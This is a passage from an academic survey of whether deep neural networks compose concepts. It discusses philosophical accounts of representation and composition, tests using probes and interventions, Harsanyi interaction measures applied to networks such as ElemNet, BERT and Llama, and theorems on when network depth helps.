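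A network merely transforms information about a property if it makes the property easier to read without producing it from simpler contents of its own. To compose concepts, the network would have to hold contents a and b and compute from them a further content c = g(a, b). The state for c would also have to depend on the states for a and b as g specifies, so if researchers change the state for a, the state for c should change accordingly.

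The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. Someone looking hard for a meaning in r could call it a sloppy detector of "both up", because r is highest when both are up. Given a thousand arbitrary units, one could probably find rough labels for quite a few.

### Whether transformation can amount to abstraction

Calling this "mere" transformation may understate what deep networks do. In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that deep convolutional networks perform "transformational abstraction". He takes up an old problem from Locke and Hume about how we form a general idea of a triangle when every triangle we see is equilateral or scalene, large or small. Buckner answers that we can convert what we see, step by step, into a format in which the irrelevant differences matter less. In an image network, pooling helps by discarding a pattern's exact position. After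 enough such steps, triangles that looked quite different lie close together in the new format.

This account fits well with the data processing inequality, because it treats abstraction as partly a matter of discarding information. It also gives some reason to think that transforming information can help form concepts. But it explains how a network might come to treat different things alike, not how it might build one meaningful content out of others. A network could be very good at abstraction without having any conceptual primitives.

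Buckner's account also risks a regress. To ignore a chair's orientation as irrelevant, it seems that you must already know what matters about chairs. If that knowledge came from an earlier abstraction, the same question arises for the earlier abstraction. In practice, the regress stops because the standard of relevance comes from outside the network. Engineers build in some tolerance to shifts in position, and training to reduce error determines what else the network ignores, since it can safely discard differences that never affect the correct answer. The drawback of this reply is that it makes what a network abstracts depend on its task, just as the groups of elements that simpler models learn depend on the property they predict.

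### What would count as a part

Sentences are composed of words, but it is unclear what the corresponding parts of a deep network would be. Words are easy to find, and everyone agrees that they mean something. We can see a network's units and layers, but a unit may respond to several unrelated things, and a single concept may be spread over many units. A network might even produce perfectly compositional outputs, such as correct interpretations of new sentences, without having any internal parts that mean anything.

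Researchers can look for directions in a layer's activations instead of units, but they still have to ask whether those directions represent concepts. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the assumption, common in this search, that every variable a model represents will have a single meaning in a good description of the model. This assumption is hard to check because "a single meaning" is imprecise.

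Methods for locating a concept typically ask a person to supply a small set of examples, or to recognise what some examples have in common. But one set of examples can fit several concepts, as the salts in ElemNet's second layer fit both charge balance and low enthalpy. It helps to look also at how concepts relate to each other. If the state for "poodle" reliably contributes to "dog", and the state for "dog" contributes less to "poodle", the network has probably learned something about what these concepts mean, and not only which pictures they apply to.

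Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, set a high standard for what counts as a part. They observed that thought is systematic: someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Their explanation was that both thoughts contain the same constituents in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement. They argued that a neural network without such constituents can't explain why thought is systematic, while a network with them is just one way of building a symbolic system, so the fact that it is a network explains nothing further.

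*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) gives an example of the difficulty. Suppose a network represents a duck by one list of numbers and a capybara by another, and represents a scene with both by adding the two lists. Addition ignores order, so a duck on a capybara gets the same total as a capybara on a duck. A network can avoid this by marking each animal's role before it adds, for instance by multiplying the list for the animal on top by one matrix and the list for the animal underneath by another. The two scenes then have different sums, and with suitable matrices it is possible to work out from the sum which animal is on top.

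Whether the duck is then a *part* of the sum depends on the kind of composition. *Compositionality* (Van Gelder, 1990) distinguishes two kinds. In concatenative composition, the parts are physically present in the whole, as words are in a written sentence. Functional composition requires only general and reliable procedures for making the whole from its parts and getting the parts back out. A number code can be functional without being concatenative. Let the duck be 2 and the capybara 3, and encode "A on B" as 2ᴬ × 3ᴮ. A duck on a capybara becomes 2² × 3³ = 108, and a capybara on a duck becomes 2³ × 3² = 72. Neither a 2 nor a 3 appears in the numeral 108, but factoring it recovers both from the exponents.

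If composition has to be concatenative, with the parts physically present in the whole, most hidden layers can be ruled out without any experiment. That seems too strict, because the question was whether simpler contents help to fix the more complex one, and functional composition allows for this. But defenders of the classical view replied, with good reason, that a part can't cause anything if it isn't physically present. The factors of 108 matter only if something downstream factors it. Similarly, extracting the duck from a layer shows only that a researcher can decompose the scene. To show that the network treats the duck as a part, one would have to change only the duck's contribution and find that later layers respond accordingly.

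The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes content-specific from non-content-specific computation. A content-specific computation works only for particular contents. A child who has memorised that 7 × 8 is 56 has a content-specific disposition, while a child who can do long multiplication has a procedure that works for any numbers. On Shea's account, basic deep networks have a large set of trained dispositions and mainly perform content-specific computation, though newer designs also perform the non-content-specific kind.

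A network could therefore compose concepts one pair at a time. It might build "brown cow" from "brown" and "cow" through weights that serve only this pair, and be unable to build "brown piano". This would meet the definition in terms of a, b and g, but Fodor and Pylyshyn would be unlikely to accept it as composition, since it doesn't make thought systematic. The difference matters a lot for the knowledge claim, because a rule that covers only familiar pairs fails on the new pairs for which a scientist would want to use it. ElemNet's predictions look somewhat like this, since they are correct for sodium chloride and wrong for boron phosphide.

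### Representing the target as a whole

Several philosophers of science have asked what a network can represent if its parts don't represent anything in particular. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, compares networks used in science to highly idealized toy models. Economists and physicists learn from models that barely resemble their targets, and established accounts explain how this can work. If these models can represent their targets, a lack of resemblance is no reason to deny that a network can represent its own.

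Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, thinks scientists use deep networks differently from toy models. With a toy model, they say what each part stands for and then reason about the parts. For example, an architect can measure the shadow of a cardboard tower to find out where the real tower's shadow will fall, because the cardboard stands for the tower and the lamp for the sun. With a network, scientists put in the numbers and read off the answer, which Kieval calls the "bare form" of such reasoning. They reach conclusions about the world without thinking about what the weights mean.

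Kieval instead looks at the network's design, which can build in knowledge of the target. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is designed to push its estimated distances between amino acids toward satisfying the triangle inequality. Under this rule, which real distances obey, going directly from A to C is never longer than going via B. Kieval holds that such design choices give scientists some reason, though not a conclusive one, to trust that the learned internal states follow real structure, even if nobody can tell what the states mean. A generic design gives them less reason. ElemNet, a plain stack of layers that takes in proportions, would presumably count as generic.

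This is sensible advice for people who build scientific models, but it creates a trade-off for anyone who wants to know what networks learn. Building in more knowledge gives engineers better grounds for trusting the result, but it makes the result weaker evidence of what training put together. If geometric structure turned up in AlphaFold 2's layers, it would be partly due to the designers. The periodic groups in ElemNet's first layer are interesting because neither the input nor the design contained them.

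Florian Boge takes a middle position with his term "functional concept proxy", which refers to a substructure of a network that sometimes gives it abilities like those a concept gives a person. A state in ElemNet that made it predict well for balanced salts and badly for unbalanced ones would qualify, whether or not it counts as a concept. Boge adds that a network may have such proxies for features that no human recognises. He calls this the problem of the "actually smart Hans", after Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its questioners. An actually smart Hans succeeds for a good reason that nobody understands. Some networks do have internal features that people couldn't interpret at first, so failing to find a familiar concept doesn't prove that there is nothing to find.

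On another recent account, understanding doesn't require familiar concepts either. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) counts a system as understanding a property if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the target, and supports reliable prediction. He argues that deep networks often meet this standard but generally fall short of scientific understanding. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn suggests that training usually finds a patchwork of local solutions first, and that little pushes the network to unify them once its predictions are good enough. Such a network could compose concepts in some places and not in others, so the question of whether it composes concepts may not have a single answer.

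### The evidence that Duede leaves out

Duede's empirical case rests on saliency maps, shortcuts and adversarial examples (inputs with tiny changes that fool a network). These all concern how a network's input relates to its output. A saliency map, for example, shows how a pixel affects the answer but not what happens in between. The lamp networks showed that networks with matching outputs can have different internal contents, so this kind of evidence can't settle whether a network composes. Duede is right that it fails to support composition, but for the same reason it can't do much to undermine composition.

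Adversarial examples show that a network's features differ from ours in some way. *ANNs and the Representation of Human Concepts* takes them as evidence that networks haven't learned human concepts, and weighs them against evidence that networks have, such as how well learned features carry over to new tasks. It concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. A network could still compose concepts that are non-human.

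Interventions are missing, and so is weight-level analysis, which examines how a later unit combines earlier ones. Both bear directly on whether a network produces c from a and b. Duede argues that we have *no good reason* to believe in composition, so the argument depends on the available evidence, and a good experiment on a particular network could defeat it for that network. The experiment couldn't show that networks compose concepts in general, which is the claim Duede's revised abstract addresses.

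Interventions can also test whether representation is global. If ElemNet had a local state for charge balance, removing it should worsen predictions for salts but leave those for metal alloys mostly intact. If no part of the network were specifically responsible for charge balance, any removal large enough to worsen predictions for salts should worsen many others too. The result may fall somewhere in between, which would still show how local the representation is.

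Kieval objects that probes and interventions are "in an important sense directed at the wrong target", because they explain the model and not the world. Showing that a network uses information about charge balance doesn't give chemists a representation they can reason with. This is true, and it matters for how much science can gain from a network. But whether a network composes concepts is a question about the model, so here we need to explain the model. Kieval's point does apply to the claim that the network has domain knowledge, because testing that claim requires comparing an internal state with something outside the network.

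In practice, researchers have to identify a state before they can change it, and the methods for dividing a network into meaningful pieces don't yet have a solid theoretical basis. So if an intervention fails, it may be because the network lacks the content they were looking for or because they divided the network in the wrong way.

### Four tests and two controls

According to *what the hell is a representation anyway*, a typical question in this research is whether a network detects fur in earlier layers than it detects limbs. Answering this requires deciding what counts as detecting fur. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposes three conditions for saying that a component represents a property. The component must carry information about the property, the rest of the system must use that information, and the component must be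 able to misrepresent the property. A component would misrepresent fur if it were in the state for fur when there was none and misled the rest of the system as a result.

The condition about misrepresentation separates representing something from merely correlating with it. Take ElemNet's doubtful prediction that KF₆ might be stable. An internal state for "charge-balanced" may have been active when it shouldn't have been, or the network may have no such state and have just extended a trend from other fluorides. The error is about charge balance only in the first case.

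Harding's conditions apply to one component at a time and don't ask where its content comes from. For composition we need to ask that too. This gives four tests:

| Test | What researchers do | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | Train a probe on the layer and check it on new examples | Whether the network uses the content |
| Use | Change the state and check whether the output changes as the content predicts | Where the content comes from |
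| Construction | Change the states for simpler contents in earlier layers and check whether the later content changes as the rule for combining them predicts | Whether the content is correct |
| Correspondence | Compare the content with independent knowledge of the target system, including cases outside the training data | Whether the network built it in stages |

The composition claim needs the first three, and the knowledge claim needs correspondence as well.

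Charge balance in ElemNet illustrates construction, the test that researchers are most likely to skip. The supposed parts are how many electrons the metal gives up and how many the non-metal takes. The test has to change only the content in question. Replacing everything about lithium in the first layer with everything about magnesium would prove nothing, since that is the same as feeding in another compound. A researcher could instead find the direction in the first layer that separates group I metals from group II metals, and shift the activations for LiCl along it. If the second layer computes balance from these parts, its state should move from "balanced" to "unbalanced". The same shift should move one-to-one LiS from "unbalanced" to "balanced". A direction that only represented "more negative enthalpy" would push both compounds the same way.

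Interventions can also mislead. Suppose only one switch is up in the lamp network, and a researcher sets h₂ to 1 to make the network respond as if both were up. The output is then 1 − 2 = −1, which isn't a possible state of the lamp. This happens because h₁ still has its value for one switch, a combination with h₂ = 1 that never occurs in normal operation. Also setting h₁ to 2 gives the correct output of 0. In a large network, researchers often can't tell which other states they would have to adjust, so a strange output may just reflect an impossible combination.

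Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research*, give a reason for fixing the prediction in advance. They argue that research on what networks have learned relies too much on intuition, with saliency maps and the study of single neurons as their main examples, and that a picture that looks right can persuade people even if it was never tested in a way that could have shown it to be wrong. The LiCl prediction is much easier to prove wrong than the claim that similar compounds lie close together, because with 86 elements and a flexible sense of similarity, some pattern will nearly always turn up.

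Even a successful prediction needs a control. One is an untrained network with the same design and random weights. By Cover's theorem, random layers make many properties easier to read, so only the difference between the trained and untrained networks can count as learned. This control is easy to run for decodability, and Stepurko and Laulainen included it in their probes of atomic networks. For use and construction, it is often better to change a random direction in the trained network by the same amount as the direction being tested, because an untrained network's outputs are already meaningless.

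The other control is to train the network again from a different random start. A content that appears in one run and not in the next isn't a stable feature of what such networks learn. Even a content that recurs will probably be in different units, because training doesn't fix which unit does what, so researchers have to compare contents or whole sets of directions. Failing this control also doesn't mean that the first network was merely transforming information. Two training runs on the staircase lamp could produce the network that counts switches and the network that compares them. Both would describe the staircase correctly in their own terms, but you couldn't use either to predict what the next run will find.

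## Measuring interactions between inputs, layer by layer

The combination claim, that later layers respond to combinations of inputs, is the easiest of the three to measure, because an interaction has an exact definition that applies to any unit in any layer. Researchers have used this definition to find which inputs a network combines and roughly where in the network it combines them. One group also treats the interactions as the network's concepts, which is much harder to defend because two networks can have identical interactions and still work quite differently inside.

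### What an interaction is

Let f be the value of a unit, or of the whole network, when two inputs can each be 0 or 1. The interaction between the inputs is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

The interaction between two inputs is the effect of raising one when the other is up, minus its effect when the other is down. If the inputs contribute separately, the two effects are equal and the interaction is zero. In the lamp network that counts switches, the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). For the lamp, it is −2.

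Even without training, interactions between inputs begin in the first hidden layer. For example, a unit with arbitrary weights, ReLU(0.7x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.6), outputs 0.6 when both inputs are 1, 0.1 when only x₁ is 1, and 0 otherwise, so its interaction is 0.5.

For more than two inputs, we need a way to leave some of them out. Let v(T) be the network's output when the inputs in the set T keep their actual values and a neutral "baseline" value, such as zero, replaces all the others. The interaction of a set S is then

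I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. With three inputs this becomes

I(123) = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(∅)

The formula takes the joint effect of the three inputs and subtracts the part that smaller groups of them already account for. The economist John Harsanyi introduced this quantity in a 1963 paper on bargaining, and mathematicians call it a Möbius transform.

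The interactions of all the sets of inputs, including the empty set, add up to exactly the network's output. For the lamp, with "down" as the baseline, each switch contributes 1 by itself and the pair contributes −2, which gives 0 when both are up. But the interactions add up this way for every function, even a table of random numbers, so the exact sum is no evidence about a network. Ten inputs have 1,024 sets, and ElemNet's 86 elements have about 8 × 10²⁵, so in practice researchers have to merge inputs, for instance by treating a patch of an image as a single input, or find a shortcut.

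### The same interaction with and without a part

Suppose a lamp burns only when three switches are all up. Here is a network that computes this in two steps:

h₁₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃)

output = ReLU(h₁₂ + h₃ − 1)

And here is a network that does it with a single unit:

output = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

Both networks give 1 when all three switches are up and 0 in the other seven cases, so the three-way interaction is 1 and every other interaction is zero. Their outputs also agree for all input values between 0 and 1. But only the two-step network builds its answer from a simpler content, "the first two switches are up". If only the third switch is up and a researcher sets h₁₂ to 1 by hand, the output changes from 0 to 1. The single-unit network has no such part to change. An interaction measured at the output therefore can't show whether a network meets the construction test,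 that is, whether it computes a content from earlier ones.

Measuring the hidden layers as well helps, but it doesn't show whether the network uses one interaction to build another. In the two-step network, the pairwise interaction appears in the first layer and the three-way interaction in the second, as expected if the network built the three-way interaction from the pairwise one. But another network could compute h₁₂ in its first layer, also pass on copies of the three switch positions, and compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) from those copies in its second layer. The interactions would appear in the same order, although h₁₂ would play no role in the result. Telling the two networks apart requires looking at the weights or intervening.

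### Reading interactions from the weights

Neural Interaction Detection, a well-known shortcut, estimates interactions from a network's weights alone. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), who introduced it in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, prove that inputs can interact only if they all feed into some common hidden unit. Inputs whose paths meet only in the final weighted sum can't interact, because a sum adds their contributions. The method therefore estimates, for each unit in the first hidden layer, how strongly the unit combines a set of inputs and how much it matters for the output.

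To measure how strongly a set of inputs interacts at a first-layer unit, the method takes the smallest absolute weight connecting any input in the set to the unit. An interaction needs all its inputs, so a zero weight from any one of them rules it out at that unit. To measure the unit's influence on the output, the method multiplies the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output and adds up these products. The estimated strength of the interaction is the product of the two measures, summed over all first-layer units.

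Tsang and colleagues tested this on ten formulas, each with ten inputs and known interactions. They trained networks with four hidden layers on data from each formula, using a penalty that pushes unneeded weights toward zero, and ranked every pair of inputs by estimated interaction strength. On average, an interacting pair ranked above a non-interacting one 92% of the time, compared with 87% for Additive Groves, a slower method based on decision trees, and 72% for classical analysis of variance. On California house prices, the method found a strong interaction between latitude and longitude, which makes sense because price depends on the location they specify together.

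This method is useful for discovering which inputs belong together in the data, but it is less reliable as a guide to what happens inside the network. It gives the pair a strength of 3 in the lamp network that counts switches, because it also counts h₁, which has no interaction on these inputs. It gives the pair a strength of 2 in the network that compares the switches, though both networks compute the same thing. The method does worse on the three-switch lamp. It gives the three-way interaction a strength of 1 in the single-unit network, but zero in the two-step network, which builds the interaction from a part, because no first-layer unit there receives all three inputs. Tsang and colleagues restrict the search to the first layer for speed and report that this works well enough in practice, but their theorem allows the common unit to be in any layer.

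An interaction can also be far from a concept. In one of the real datasets, the task was to tell the letters A–M from N–Z using 16 measurements of each letter's image. The method returned a single interaction of all 16 inputs as the strongest. That plausibly describes a hard and rather arbitrary distinction, but it doesn't identify anything like a stroke or a curve.

Merz, Richman and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models with Marginal Attribution by Conditioning on Quantiles*, did go through a network layer by layer. Their network predicts the share of bike rentals in Washington DC that casual users make in a given hour, as opposed to registered users. It has three hidden layers of 20, 15 and 10 units, and it learned from 17,379 hours of data on things like the time of day, the season and the weather. Its units use a smooth curve instead of the ReLU, so an interaction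 between two inputs has a simple counterpart in calculus, the mixed second derivative

∂²f / ∂xⱼ∂xₖ

which measures how the effect of one input changes as the other grows. The largest interactions were between working day and hour, working day and month, and hour and month. It's easy to see why: three in the afternoon is a different kind of hour on a Sunday than on a Tuesday.

Merz and colleagues then treated the activations of the first hidden layer as inputs and measured how much they interacted in the rest of the network. They did the same for the second layer. Substantial interactions remained after the first layer, which the researchers interpret as mainly smoothing the inputs. The interactions were much smaller after the second layer, so they conclude that this layer "takes care of the interaction effects".

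This measures only the combining that is still to come. That is an advantage, because it distinguishes the two networks for the three-switch lamp. After the first layer, h₁₂ and h₃ still have an interaction of 1 in the two-step network, while nothing is left to combine in the single-unit network. But the interactions had to disappear at some layer, because the last step before the output scale is a weighted sum, in which the units of the final hidden layer can't interact. The finding that most of them disappeared in the second layer is informative, but it concerns one small network and doesn't indicate whether any unit in that layer stands for something like "leisure time".

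### Interactions as concepts

A research group around Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University uses Harsanyi's formula more ambitiously, to define the concepts in a network. In the group's standard example, a network processes the sentence "he is a green hand". The words "green" and "hand" together push it toward the meaning "beginner", and masking either word removes the effect. The group calls the set {green, hand} an interaction concept.

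In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) worry that I(S) might be "just a mathematical transformation" that makes the contributions add up, so they list properties that real concepts should have and check whether the interactions have them. They train networks on wireless signals, tic-tac-toe positions, images, and 3D shapes, and count an interaction as salient if it is larger than 5% of the largest one for the same input.

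First, a network should need only a few concepts for each input. Each input had about 20 to 80 salient interactions, and the rest had almost no effect. Second, the same concepts should recur in different inputs. With a stricter cut-off of 10%, a list of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient ones in a category. Third, an interaction should usually push the answer in the same direction, and on average it did so in more than 80% of the inputs where it was salient.

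Li and Zhang also compared networks trained separately on the same task. Between 50% and 95% of the salient interactions in one network were also salient in the other, and the share was higher for stronger interactions. For randomly chosen sets of the same size, the overlap was usually below 5%.

These results depend on what the networks had to learn. When the researchers gave some of the training examples wrong labels, or added noise to the inputs, the interactions recurred less and pushed less consistently in one direction. In another experiment, they coloured all the birds blue and all the backgrounds red. Networks trained on these images relied much less on interactions between patches, presumably because the colour of a single patch was enough. This answers part of the worry, because it shows that the interactions reflect something about the task and not only the formula.

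The agreement between networks doesn't establish that these interactions are concepts. The two lamp networks have identical interactions (1, 1 and −2, with "down" as the baseline), but one counts switches and the other compares them. Any two networks that give the same outputs on masked and unmasked inputs must have the same interactions, because interactions are calculated from those outputs. Li and Zhang found that networks trained on the same task respond similarly to masked inputs, which is interesting but describes the networks' outputs rather than how they compute them. Random sets are also an easy comparison to beat. If salient interactions tend to involve few inputs, two networks will share more of them than random sets do, so it would be fairer to use random sets with the same mix of orders.

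The meaning of an interaction often comes from the researchers' choice of inputs. For the 3D shapes, the inputs were eight to ten parts that people had already marked and named, such as the light, seat and front wheel of a motorbike. An interaction between the light, front wheel and middle of the frame sounds meaningful because each input already has a meaning. That combination made the network more confident that the shape was a motorbike, but the combination of handle, front wheel and front frame usually made it less confident. It's not obvious what concepts these combinations would be.

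"Green hand" is also an awkward example of composition because it's an idiom, so you can't work out that it means "beginner" from what "green" and "hand" mean. The interaction is large because the words have an effect together that they don't have separately. In a compositional phrase like "brown cow", a network could add the contribution of "brown" to that of "cow", and the interaction would be zero. An interaction measures how far the inputs' combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and concepts can compose with or without such a difference.

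### What each layer adds and drops

Harsanyi's formula needs a single number for each masked input, but a hidden layer has many activations. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, get around this with a probe. They train a linear classifier on each layer's activations to do the network's own task, and then calculate the interactions in the classifier's score for the correct answer,

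v = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer. They did this for image networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), and for two language models, BERT and DistilBERT, trained to judge whether a film review is positive. At the final layer of the image networks, about 22 interactions per digit and about 46 per photograph were salient.

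They then compared each layer's interactions with those of the final layer. If an interaction has strength 0.5 at some layer and 0.8 at the final layer, then 0.5 is already present at the earlier layer and the later layers add 0.3. If it goes from 0.8 to 0.5 instead, the network has "forgotten" 0.3. If it changes sign, the two layers have none of that interaction in common.

In most of the networks, probes on early layers found fewer high-order interactions than probes on later layers. By the middle layers, these networks had most of the interactions they would use at the end, along with many redundant ones they would not use. The share of redundant interactions first rose and then fell, so the later layers mainly removed them. In the ResNet-20 image networks, the later layers added almost nothing new and dropped redundant high-order interactions, but interactions of very high order were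 often still incomplete in late layers.

This is probably the most direct evidence on whether interactions grow from layer to layer, and it supports only part of that idea. Combinations do accumulate at first, but much of what the later layers do is selection. That fits awkwardly with the textbook picture, in which each layer assembles something larger. (Selection could still be useful for forming concepts, as on Buckner's view that abstraction consists partly in discarding irrelevant differences.)

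However, the probe makes "forgotten" hard to interpret. When there are two classes, the probe's score is a weighted sum of the activations, so its interactions are the same weighted sum of the units' interactions. On the hidden layer of the lamp network that counts switches, a probe for the lamp can use h₁ − 2h₂, which has an interaction of −2. On the same layer, a probe for "at least one switch is up" would use h₁ − h₂, which has an interaction of −1. An interaction can therefore disappear from the measurements because the probe gives it no weight, even though the units still carry it.

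Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the network may not use what a probe finds. They respond that this is part of their result, since middle layers contain a lot that the network later drops. But a probe trained on a middle layer may also combine the units in ways that the next layer never does, so their measurements are a refined test of what can be decoded from a layer.

### Why high orders are fragile

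Interactions among many inputs seem to be harder for networks to handle. Liu, Deng and colleagues, in *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts*, explain this by the effect of noise. They write an interaction as a sum of products with at least one factor for each input that takes part. In the simplest product, small random noise εᵢ turns each factor into 1 + εᵢ/τ, where τ is the distance between an input's actual value and its baseline. If the noise has standard deviation σ, each factor has an average of 1 and an average square of 1 + (σ/τ)². The noise in different inputs is independent, so the average squares multiply, and the variance of the product is

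(1 + (σ/τ)²)^|S| − 1

When σ is half of τ, this gives 0.25 for one input, about 2 for five, and about 8.3 for ten. With ten inputs, the typical fluctuation is almost three times the average effect. The growth is exponential, but it is hard to notice when the noise is weak. When σ is a tenth of τ, the variance for ten inputs is only about 10.5 times the variance for one.

The argument from this product to a whole interaction is not rigorous, because the interaction is a weighted sum of many such products and the weights follow no clear pattern. The experiments are more convincing. Liu and colleagues added slight noise to the inputs of several image networks and two networks for tabular data. The variance of the interactions rose roughly exponentially with their order, and the networks learned low-order interactions first. Cheng and colleagues also found that low-order interactions were more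 stable under noise and more likely to appear in several networks.

An interaction's order is a poor measure of how complex a concept is, so this result for high-order interactions is weak evidence against the view that deep networks build complex concepts reliably. Liu and colleagues write that they "do not think such interactive concepts fit humans' cognition", and give the example of a big ball and a small one. People recognise both equally easily, but a network may need an interaction of much higher order for the big ball, because it covers more pixels and the network has to check that they all have the same colour.

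The order of an interaction also depends on how the researchers divide the image. Liu and colleagues used patches to make the calculation feasible. A ball that covers 16 patches would cover only four if the patches were twice as wide and high, so the order of the interaction would fall from 16 to 4 without any change in the network or the ball. The hierarchy in which edges combine into parts and parts into objects is supposed to be a hierarchy of contents, which counting inputs doesn't measure.

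### What it means to leave an input out

Every Harsanyi interaction depends on the baseline, the value that stands in for a missing input. The choice can make an interaction appear or vanish. Take h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) when both switches are up. With a baseline of 0, the interaction is 1, as before. Now use 0.5, the average position of a switch that is up half the time:

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0.5) − f(0.5, 1) + f(0.5, 0.5) = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0

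The unit that detects "both up" no longer has an interaction. Each switch now contributes 0.5 separately.

Using the average also makes the interactions in the two lamp networks differ. When both switches are up, the interaction is 0 in the network that counts them and −1 in the network that compares them. The networks give the same output for every position a real switch can have, but not for a switch that is halfway up, which neither was built for. Interactions measured this way therefore depend on how a network responds to inputs that never occur.

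The baselines in these studies vary. Li and Zhang used the average value for tables and most images, zero for handwritten digits, and the centre of the object for 3D shapes. Liu and colleagues moved each input a fixed distance toward its average. Cheng and colleagues used the average for images and a special "mask" symbol for text. They note that such choices can bias the results, and point to a method from the same group that learns better baselines. That may help, but it also gives researchers one more thing to adjust.

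For some inputs, no baseline seems right. The interaction between sodium and chlorine in sodium chloride is an obvious one to measure, but the formula requires the energy with the chlorine left out. Setting chlorine's share to zero gives ElemNet a substance that is half sodium and half nothing, which can't exist. Raising sodium's share to fill the gap changes both inputs.

### Does sparsity show anything about concepts?

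Much of the case for interaction concepts rests on sparsity, the finding that only a few interactions matter for each input. Whether a function is sparse depends on the terms in which you describe it. Harsanyi's formula uses AND terms, which are active when all the inputs in a set are present. Cheng and colleagues add OR terms, which are active when at least one is present. A third option is a Fourier description. Each of its terms also belongs to a set of inputs, but its value is +1 when an even number of them are present and −1 when an odd number are. Here is how many terms three simple lamps need in each description:

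| The lamp burns when | AND terms | OR terms | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three switches are up | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| at least one switch is up | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| an odd number of switches are up | 7 | 7 | 2 |

*Fourier terms include the constant.*

Each lamp looks simple in one description and complicated in the others. If a short list of AND terms can describe the function a network computes, then AND terms suit that function, but the network may not contain a unit or direction for each term.

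Allowing both AND and OR terms makes short lists easier to find. There are then about twice as many terms as masked inputs, so many different lists reproduce the outputs exactly. Cheng and colleagues' method searches for the sparsest one. It can also adjust the outputs by up to 4% of the difference between the outputs for the full and fully masked inputs. These are reasonable ways to get a readable description, but part of the sparsity comes from the search. Running the same search on an untrained network could show how much.

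Cheng and colleagues also cite a proof by members of the group that AND interactions are sparse whenever a network meets three conditions on how smoothly it responds to randomly masked inputs. The proof explains why sparsity is found so widely, but it also means that any function that meets the conditions will have few salient interactions, whether or not it contains anything like concepts.

Newer work makes more modest claims. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) looks for interactions in language models whose inputs are hundreds of words long, too long to check every set of words. The method masks random selections of words, records the model's outputs, trains decision trees to predict them, and extracts the Fourier terms from the trees. It matches the accuracy of an earlier method, SPEX, with about a tenth as many runs of the model. SPEX needed about 20,000 runs for an input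 with 100 parts. ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a method that gives each word a separate effect. Interactions clearly matter in these models, and about 200 terms were enough to describe them in the two tasks where the researchers checked.

The method relies on large high-order terms usually coming with the corresponding terms of one order lower. Butler and colleagues found this pattern in more than 80% of the possible cases when they examined 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. The pattern can't show that a model built larger combinations out of smaller ones, because a plain AND also produces it. The single-unit network for the three-switch lamp has no parts, but its Fourier description consists of eight terms of equal size, one for every set of switches, so each high-order term comes with all the lower-order ones.

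Butler and colleagues write that their method answers the question "what combinations of inputs matter?" and that working out how the model computes with those combinations is a separate, later task.

Butler and colleagues also applied the method to a model's "attention heads", the components that move information between positions in a text. A transformer has several in each layer. The researchers treated the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, as the inputs, and measured how removing different combinations affected its answers to test questions. Heads in the same layer interacted more in deeper layers. Using the interactions to choose which heads to remove let the researchers remove more of them than rating each head separately did. This is closer to an intervention than masking words, because it changes something inside the model. Heads in the same layer don't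 receive each other's results, so if two of them interact, some later step must combine what they produce. But the size of the interaction doesn't show which step that is or what it computes.

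## Theory: when depth helps and when training finds the parts

Measurements of interactions show which inputs a network combines, but not why it would combine them in stages. Mathematicians have proved a good deal about this for simplified networks. Some theorems concern what a deep network can compute with few units, and others concern what training will find. Most of the theorems don't settle whether the intermediate results mean anything.

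### What a deep network can compute cheaply

A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs if it has enough units, so the case for depth rests on how many units are enough. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, compare shallow and deep networks on functions that combine their inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, like a knockout tournament. With eight inputs, such a function has the form

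f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)))

where each h is a smooth function of two numbers. Let n be the number of inputs, ε the largest error we accept, and m the smoothness (the number of continuous derivatives each h has). Leaving out constants, the number of units that guarantees this accuracy is

shallow: ε^(−n/m)

deep: (n − 1) × ε^(−2/m)

For eight inputs, a smoothness of 2 and an error of 0.1, this gives 10,000 units for the shallow network and 70 for the deep one. For 16 inputs, it gives 100 million for the shallow network and 150 for the deep one. The deep network needs so few units because it has a separate group for each h, and each group handles only two inputs. Each group's output has a small error, but the smoothness of the functions keeps these errors from growing much through the later layers.

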